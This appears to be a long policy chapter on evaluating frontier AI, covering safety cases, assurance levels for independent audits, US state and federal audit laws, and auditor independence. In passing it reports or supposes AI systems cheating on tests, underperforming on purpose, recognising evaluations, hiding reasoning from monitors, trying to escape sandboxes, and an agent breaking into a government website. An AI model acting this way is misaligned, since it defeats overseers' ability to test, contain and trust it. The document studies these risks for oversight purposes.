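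Evaluators should test a model both with its safeguards off and with them on. Testing with safeguards off shows what a thief who stole the weights might be able to do, or what could happen if the filters failed. Evaluators need the safeguards on to learn how well they work against people trying to get around them. A company that reports only the results with safeguards on may conceal a dangerous ability that people could use if someone later defeats the filters.

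Evaluators should decide how to score cheating before they start. They could report the result under each scoring method, as METR did, and replace tasks that the model can solve by cheating. They should also report the cheating separately, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

Disclosure should include the model version, harness, budget, number of runs, scoring rules and margin of error. Where publishing these details would be dangerous, reviewers should have confidential access to them. AISI writes down its methods, and the form its results will take, before it gets access to a model. A standard could require developers to do the same and to account for every run, including those they abandoned.

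Developers should retest a model when they retrain it, give it new tools or change its safeguards, and also when outsiders find better ways to use it, even if the developer has changed nothing. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. A rule that required tests only for new models would have missed that increase.

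## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

Test results don't show that a system is safe without an argument connecting them to that conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, failed a test of laboratory planning and passed a check on its account controls. A reader still doesn't know whether those were the right tests, how much danger the other 2% represents, or whether the results will hold for the model's actual users. A developer that writes a safety case has to answer those questions.

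*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies safety engineering methods to AI. In safety engineering, a safety case consists of a top-level claim about a particular system, use and setting, the sub-claims that would have to be true for that claim to hold, evidence for each sub-claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A good case also states how each sub-claim could turn out to be false.

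Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, which makes gaps easier to spot. Feakins and colleagues found one in a published template for AI, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but no argument connecting the two. A model might fail a hacking test because it can't hack or because the testers gave it poor tools, and the developer would have to use the missing argument to rule out the second explanation.

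### Where the method comes from

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations in 1992 required it. Railway companies had to write safety cases from 1994, when the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. The Ministry of Defence asks for them on ships, aircraft and weapons.

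These regulators set a goal and leave each operator to argue how its installation meets it, because no single rulebook suits platforms that differ in age, layout and water depth. The approach is attractive for AI for the same reason. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* says developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do so.

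Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system, but most AI safety cases begin with a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made over years, and firing birds into it is one late check among many. The usual AI argument is closer to a claim that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none.

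Part of this difference is unavoidable, since AI developers don't design a model's abilities the way engineers design a brake's functions. But developers do make choices during training that affect safety, such as whether to leave hazardous material out of the training data, or whether to turn down a more capable design because its reasoning would be harder to read. If the safety case only begins at release, developers don't have to justify those choices.

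### A worked case

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example of a safeguard rule. If a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to make it do so. A safety case would have to define "easy" and show that the system meets the rule.

Take a model that the developer hosts on its own servers and offers to the public. The top claim might be: "For the next six months, with the present safeguards running, access to this model will not raise a novice's chance of building a biological weapon by more than a tenth." The comparison is with what the novice could do using the internet and other available models. The developer might support the claim like this:

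| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| A. The developer knows all the important ways the model could help a novice | Specialists' analysis of where novices fail | The specialists missed one, or novices now fail at different steps |
| B. The safeguards block nearly all of that help, even when people try to get around them | Several weeks of attempts by skilled testers | Real attackers have longer, and share what works |
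| C. Novices can't get a copy of the model without its safeguards | Security tests and access records | An insider copied the weights and nobody noticed |
| D. Staff will notice a failure and repair it before it matters | Drills that time the response to planted misuse | Real misuse is spread over many accounts |

The right-hand column also shows when the developer should withdraw the claim. If someone publishes a reliable way around the filters, B is false and the case no longer holds, however good the original test results were.

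The argument needs all four sub-claims, so doubt about any of them passes to the top. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in A, 90% in B, 97% in C and 90% in D. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

Four sub-claims that each look solid therefore support only 75% confidence in the argument. If they aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 72%, if the failures never overlap, to 90%, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim. If the new trick against the filters cuts confidence in B to 50%, the total drops to about 41%, and no improvement to the other three can raise it above 50%.

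A 75% figure means there is a 25% chance that the developer is relying on reasoning that doesn't hold, not a 25% chance of a weapon. Even if that reasoning is wrong, most novices will still fail to make one, for reasons unrelated to the model. The inputs are only judgements, and their main use is to show where more evidence would help. Here, another month spent on security tests for C would add much less than a month spent on B or D.

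A second, separate argument can help more. Suppose the developer also has evidence that makes it 60% confident that the model wouldn't be much help to a novice even with its safeguards off. The top claim now holds if either argument does, and confidence in it rises from 75% to about 87%. It can't go above 95%, though, because both arguments depend on A. If the specialists misunderstood what holds novices back, the developer tested the model for the wrong abilities and blocked the wrong requests.

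The 60% would be hard to defend with existing evidence, since the laboratory trial with novices was small and used older models.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four categories: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the AI can be trusted not to cause one although it could, or that credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

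Inability is the simplest argument to make and the first to stop working. The developer needs tests that draw out everything the model can do, and has to repeat them for each new model and each new set of tools. Once a model succeeds, the developer can no longer use this argument, as is now the case for OpenAI with Astra and cyberattacks. Even before then, the argument is weaker if the model might be able to underperform on purpose.

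With a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and shows that restrictions and monitoring would stop it. The evidence comes from people, or other models, trying hard to defeat those measures. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This testing has to improve as fast as the models do. If next year's model is better at escaping its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) than anything that tested it this year, this year's clean result is weak evidence that the sandbox will contain it.

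An argument from trustworthiness would hold up better as abilities grow, but it needs evidence that nobody yet knows how to get in full. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough, because the model may have recognised them. Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI shows what the sub-claims might look like. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
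- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The second and third depend heavily on the last. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, a record with no observed attempts is much less reassuring. This is a weakness for a model like Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less than its predecessors' did.

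Deference to AI advisers is meant for systems too capable for people to assess unaided. Before relying on an adviser, a developer would need a convincing case that it was honest and competent, which brings back all the difficulties of the trustworthiness argument. An adviser trained like the system under review might also have the same faults.

Developers can combine these arguments and change the mix over a model's life. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight once people are using the model for practical work.

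### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. People and AI agents would review the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Developers would track how often the model recognises a test and block further progress if the rate reached a set level. They would also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders,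 so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

For containment, developers should use saved versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, after checking that this is safe. They should log agents' actions to storage that nobody can edit afterwards. Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions, even if that means more false alarms, and should be able to alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

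Mowshowitz's outline in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes recorded dissent and exercises in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run. Developers would also have to account for the remaining risk, be able to return to an earlier version of the model, and investigate and disclose misalignment incidents.

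The proposal covers only reinforcement learning and leaves out internal and external deployment. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules. It also acknowledged that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. By November, OpenAI said safety cases and its other new requirements were slowing releases.

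Most of the guidelines describe things to do, and a developer could do all of them without showing that the risk is low enough. Someone would still have to argue from those measures to the safety case's top claim, that the system is safe enough. For example, if a monitor catches 99% of misaligned actions, they would have to explain why missing the other 1% is tolerable over a run in which agents take millions of actions.

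Mowshowitz thinks full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the treatment of residual risk depends on listing the risks. He also wants blocked or abandoned attempts to count as misalignment incidents. If an agent tries to break out and the sandbox holds, the attempt supports the safety case's sub-claim about containment but counts against its sub-claim about alignment. A developer that records only successful escapes would miss this evidence of misalignment.

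### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have caught the design flaws that caused the accident by letting fuel reach a very hot pipe. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser had accepted the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, which meant that people wrote the safety case to document a conclusion they had already reached.

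Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and AI developers face stronger pressure towards it than BAE did. A finished model has cost a lot of money, competitors are close behind, and the staff writing the case know which answer their employer wants. The belief that the last few models caused no disaster can weaken a safety case as the Nimrod's flying record did, even though the new model may have abilities the earlier ones lacked.

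Even honest authors tend to look for evidence that supports the claim they are arguing for. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticises safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to those written after the model is finished.

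That answers part of the objection, because starting early gives the authors more chances to change the design, but they can still be biased at every stage. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" to remind authors what to look for. Clymer and colleagues would have reviewers consider a risk case alongside the safety case, so that somebody argues the other side. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But that history is a weak reason to dismiss a second team whose job is to show that the model is dangerous. With the same access and enough time, such a team would directly counter the bias that Greenblatt describes. Outside reviewers can do some of this too, if they are free to reject the case.

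### Confidence about unknown dangers

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more basic criticism. It appears in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that publishes authors' personal views. The paper reviews five company safety frameworks, a broader target than safety cases. The versions it reviews date from March 2025 or earlier, and some have since changed.

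They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for those they can't detect. They found that the frameworks mostly dealt with dangers developers could already detect, did less to improve detection, and did almost nothing to allow for dangers developers couldn't detect. Anthropic's framework, for example, promised a compelling case that the dangers it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. But it left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic didn't yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small.

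They want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has identified, and to halt when it exceeds the expected benefits. They also warn that partial protection can be nearly useless against something that searches for gaps. Covering 99% of the ways in can mean stopping only 1% of attacks if the attacker finds the remaining gap.

In the worked case, this criticism applies mainly to A, the sub-claim that the developer knows all the important routes. The 95% was a guess, and it limits confidence in everything else. The multiplication also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an intelligent opponent would look for whichever sub-claim was false.

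A safety case can address part of the criticism. The developer has to state A openly and defend it, so a reviewer can ask what supports the 95%. A company that only reports its test results never has to make the claim. The developer can also add protections that don't depend on knowing the route, such as limits on what any one account can do. But the method can't provide a sound estimate for dangers that nobody has imagined.

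Collman and colleagues would probably say that an honest safety case should then fail. They think building superintelligence with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster, and that companies avoid publishing risk estimates because honest ones would make them look reckless. On that view, the companies that would write safety cases are a bigger problem than the safety cases themselves. A developer that can't support its top claim is supposed to stop, which is what these critics want.

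### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under an if-then commitment, the developer adds safeguards once there is reason to think a model has a dangerous ability. One advantage, according to the Carnegie Endowment, is that people can agree to such commitments without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. Under a safety-case rule, the developer must first show that the system is safe enough, and can't go ahead if nobody can tell. For example, Apollo's inconclusive testing of Astra wouldn't delay a release under the first rule, but would leave the safety case incomplete under the second.

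There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the training records and the staff who built the model, and it earns the revenue. An outsider trying to prove that a system is dangerous would need access that only the developer can give. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he quit, says that learning from mistakes after release "guarantees periodic failures". He thinks models are becoming too powerful for that approach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

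OpenAI has already taken on some of the burden of showing that its work is safe. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. Similarly, when an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

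Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the threshold and what it takes to pass. Until someone settles those, nobody can tell how much developers would have to prove.

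Meeting it takes money and time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring increased the computing power used for the activity it covers by an estimated 20%, and that the new security requirements significantly delayed research. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused while engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, because a general pause would also have delayed the research that could supply the missing evidence.

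When a developer can't meet the burden of proof, other people lose too. A hospital may go without a better diagnostic tool, and a small software company may go without a model that could have found the flaws in its product. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates when a treatment arrives two years late. A regulator that demanded near-certainty for every use would block many beneficial uses while preventing little additional harm.

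The developer can often make a narrower claim instead. In the biology example, it might offer the full model only to 200 vaccine laboratories whose staff it has checked, and give the public a version that declines advanced biology questions. The claim about novices becomes much easier to support for the laboratories, although the developer would need a new sub-claim about insiders with expertise. The public version needs its own case, but a filter failure matters less if the underlying model has also lost much of the dangerous knowledge. A regulator could also require less confidence when the developer can reverse a release within hours.

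For some systems, a developer may be unable to make a safety case even for a narrow use, because the danger arises during training or from the model's own behaviour. The developer would then have to wait for better science, possibly for years, and lose ground to any competitor that didn't have to make the same case.

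## Independent audit

A developer can write a safety case and then approve it itself, leaving outsiders unable to tell whether the evidence is any good. In an independent audit, someone outside the company examines that evidence. The auditor can check whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires (a compliance audit), or judge whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable (an adequacy audit).

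### How a weak framework passes

Suppose that, under a developer's framework, staff ask each new model 50 dangerous biology questions, a safety committee considers the results, and the company may delay the release if the model answers any of them. The next model answers four, the committee discusses this for ten minutes, and the company releases the model on schedule.

A compliance auditor would find a log of all 50 questions and the minutes of the meeting. The company would pass, because it promised only that it "may" delay a release. An adequacy auditor would ask why four dangerous answers changed nothing. They would also object to the test, because even with no dangerous answers to 50 questions, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

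This difference matters under California's SB 53, which holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

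The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state faces in applying the law. That choice determines how much an auditor can check. An auditor could easily verify the claim "we pay six virologists to spend 200 hours trying to get past the filters", but not "we test for biological risks", which could describe almost anything.

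Compliance audits are still useful, because a company that skips its own tests poses more risk than one that runs them. They are also easier to do fairly than audits of whether safety measures are adequate, since two competent auditors checking compliance from the same records should reach the same answer. To judge adequacy, an auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a limit, so a private audit firm has to choose one.

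### How closely the auditor looks

Audits also differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Access | If the developer is mistaken | If the developer is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Finds dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Misses deliberate concealment |
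| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Finds sloppy work and cherry-picked results in the areas it samples | Misses hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant internal messages, plus computing records | Finds significant safety gaps | Finds most concealment, including large hidden training runs |
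| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Quickly finds any failure that would undermine a key safety claim | Finds even fairly small hidden runs |

Suppose a developer says its new model can't carry out a cyberattack, but the model can. The developer may have mistakenly tested the model with broken tools, or may know the truth and have given the auditors a weaker model.

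At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for a few weeks. With working tools, they might find the ability and expose the mistake. But they rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they could test the weaker model without realising it.

AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, so they have a good chance of noticing the broken tools if they pick the right test. They also compare the statistical signature of the model they were given with that of the model customers use, which should expose the swap. They would probably still miss a dangerous model that the company trained secretly and used only internally.

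A company would find it much harder to hide a model at AAL-3, because auditors can account for the company's computing power. If thousands of chips ran for a month without explanation, the auditors can ask why. This works only if the company hasn't tampered with the monitoring and at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, auditors would not assume that the monitoring is intact. They would test the chips for tampering, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

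They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and a sensible minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and suggest that "leading" might mean having built a system in the past year that was within three months of the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

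They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. A company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years could have a $1 million audit every year for about 0.3% of that budget. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an audit, although staff time and delays would add to it.

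A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The level also doesn't determine which question the auditor asks. An AAL-4 compliance audit of the framework with 50 biology questions might establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company asked all 50, without assessing whether they were an adequate test of safety.

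Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguards, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would review governance once or twice a year, examine major events, such as a training run or release, as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so a yearly audit alone would be too slow.

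### Auditors inside the company

A developer can also have an internal audit team, separate from the people who build and sell the models. The team reports to the board, so a manager whose work it criticises can't easily suppress the finding. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. But when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers, seven got zero for internal audit.

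Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. At the model level, auditors check whether tests and filters work. This gives the most direct evidence of danger but needs scarce specialists, can delay releases, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. In the surrounding systems, they examine access controls, monitoring and the security of the weights. Governance audits, which cover matters such as who can approve or stop a release, cost least and stay valid longest, but they provide little evidence of what a model can do.

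An internal audit team would be well suited to catching the kind of failure behind Anthropic's three breaches, in which misconfigured tests reached real organisations. Staff auditors could check every week that test environments are isolated, whereas an outside firm might come once a year. They can also see sensitive material without the company sending it elsewhere.

However, the company still employs its internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues suggest having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists, but they recognise that in-house and mixed teams may be less independent than a fully outsourced one. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Internal audit also does little if the directors already know about a danger and want to launch anyway, because the auditors report to them and the public may never hear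 of it.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but lets them decide how. An internal team could do this, and could also help an outside auditor by keeping good records, as long as the auditor checks a sample of the team's work.

### What the rules require

American rules differ even on whether a developer needs an outside audit at all.

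| Rule or proposal | Is an audit compulsory? | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | An independent third party | Signed July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A registered auditor, who may also hold a state designation | Signed September 2026 |
| California's November report | Yes, from training through deployment | A licensed verification organisation | Needs legislation |
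| White House Accord | No | An outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 was the first law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. It applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based. OpenAI endorsed the law. The audits' value will depend on their criteria. If auditors only check that a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will find the audits easy to pass.

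California's two laws regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who carries out a covered AI audit in California to register with the state first. Under the conditions Mondaq describes, auditors can't assess their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. An audit firm can't assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. The firm must keep its reports for ten years and can be removed from the register for a violation.

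SB 813 adds an optional designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by May 2027, a deadline that Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward by order. Courts may consider an audit as evidence if someone later sues the developer.

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 also requires the report to describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, which is another question of compliance. An earlier version of SB 813 would also have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text, in CalMatters'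 *SB 813* (2026), has no such standards. Designated organisations could still offer adequacy audits, since they need the expertise for them, but developers don't have to buy them.

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report also proposes faster incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers.

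This comes much closer to an adequacy audit, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail the state's standard. It also gives the verifiers a lot of influence. If the standard requires a model to resist determined attackers, whoever writes the test decides whether "determined" means ten hours or ten weeks of effort. If companies can choose their verifier, competing verifiers might be tempted to write easier tests.

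**Federal measures** are less settled. The Associated Press reported in September that the White House Accord, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord could get useful audits started before Congress acts, but agreeing to have an auditor doesn't commit a company to following the auditor's recommendations.

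The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). It would also require public reports on new models, which would give auditors specific claims to check.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose two firms audit the same developer. One says the model needs two more months of testing, and the other approves it in three weeks. The developer hires the second firm again the next year. Both firms learn that approving models quickly gets them more work, even though nobody offered a bribe.

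Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators, and she asks what they avoid saying so that companies will let them back in.

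Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. SB 813 lets an audited company pay its auditor at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. This prevents the company from offering a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor next time, which is why Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban insufficient.

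Another common safeguard limits how much an auditor earns from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. This is hard to apply when so few companies build frontier AI. Without other work, an auditor would need at least seven such clients, all paying the same, to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An auditor could then criticise one company without losing that company's fee. But if the AI companies jointly control how the money is distributed, auditors may still hesitate to offend the industry.

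California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them. This addresses the problem most directly, because an auditor wouldn't win its next job by pleasing the developer. It might win the job by pleasing state officials, though, and officials who want AI companies to stay in California might prefer a lenient auditor. Publishing the assignment rules, or choosing at random among qualified firms, would make favouritism harder.

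The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge could raise useful money, but it would widen the price gap between thorough and quick audits while companies still choose their auditors.

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the one the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would inspect audits and could take away an auditor's accreditation. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Sharing results would expose some lazy audits, though many of the most important details would have to stay confidential.

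People also disagree about whether making audits compulsory would improve them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan also worries about companies testing for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it.

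A company that invites an auditor may be more open with them than one that is legally required to accept an audit. But the companies most in need of an audit are the least likely to invite one, and an auditor who finds something serious may not be invited back. A law can require a minimum level of auditing and still let companies do more.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Even a well-paid, independent auditor can't do much without access. In September, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman soon endorsed the idea. That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for this work. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish, and they want each company to admit more than one group of evaluators.

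Progress on embedding evaluators has been slower. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to pay embedded evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts. Apollo has since agreed to assess OpenAI's models for subversion, so at least one evaluator now has a definite job.

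Employees who work alongside an evaluator also have to feel able to talk. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. But if employees believe Balesni, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

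Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and stolen model weights could do far more harm than an incomplete audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods already used in other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or letting each member of a team see only part of the sensitive material. Anthropic and AISI have tested secure computing environments that protect both sides' information, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass them.

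If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

Good access doesn't make up for a lack of independence. An evaluator whom the developer pays can't provide AAL-3, even if they work inside the company and can examine every model, because that level requires the money to come from someone else. Embedding evaluators can also weaken their independence over time, since it is harder to write a damning report about people they have come to know. Rotating the evaluators would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

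### Too few people to do the work

AI companies depend on a few small groups for independent audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, most of them nonprofits. An audit of a general-purpose model may need specialists in cybersecurity, biology, privacy and mental health, as well as people who can judge a company's incentives. Analysts expect about 30 models above the 10²⁶ compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each model took a full team four months to audit, the work would require ten teams in 2027 and 67 in 2030. Auditing whole companies instead of individual models would mean fewer but larger audits.

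Many of the people with the skills to audit AI companies have worked for those companies or own shares in them. Careers in the field overlap so much that a strict ban on past and future connections would be hard to apply. Of the people who wrote or advised on Carnegie's report about SB 53, one has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports under the law. These moves don't show that their work on the report was biased. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they assess. Recent employees could still help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their connections.

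Licensing could make the shortage worse. If the law requires an audit and only four firms have a licence, those firms can charge more and choose their clients. An established developer can book its audits a year ahead, while a newcomer may have a finished model and no one available to assess it. The licensed firms would also have a reason to support rules that keep new auditors out. A rule meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from competition.

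Cost could also matter. The developer of Lantern, the hypothetical model from earlier, spends about $20 million a year on AI. A $1 million audit would take 5% of that, compared with 0.3% of annual spending for the company that spends $1 billion over three years. Illinois avoids this problem by covering only large developers, which probably excludes Lantern's developer.

A lighter audit for smaller developers is a better compromise. Lantern's developer would pay between 1.5% and 3% of its yearly AI budget at the AAL-1 prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate. Auditors could examine the developer more closely if the first check found something worrying. The state could also let auditors reuse earlier work that meets the same requirements, as SB 813 encourages, and let specialist firms contribute to an audit without qualifying as lead auditors.

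California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, which should bring in more firms. Accountants know how to trace records and spot missing documents, so they could help with compliance audits fairly soon. For an adequacy audit, they would need to work with people who understand how a model might evade a test or help someone make a pathogen, and those people are the scarcest.

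## Incident reporting, powers to stop, and liability

Even many auditors will miss some failures, so a standard also has to specify whom a developer must tell when something goes wrong, when a government can step in, and who pays for the damage. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026, the law provided little guidance on these questions.

### The Medicare portal

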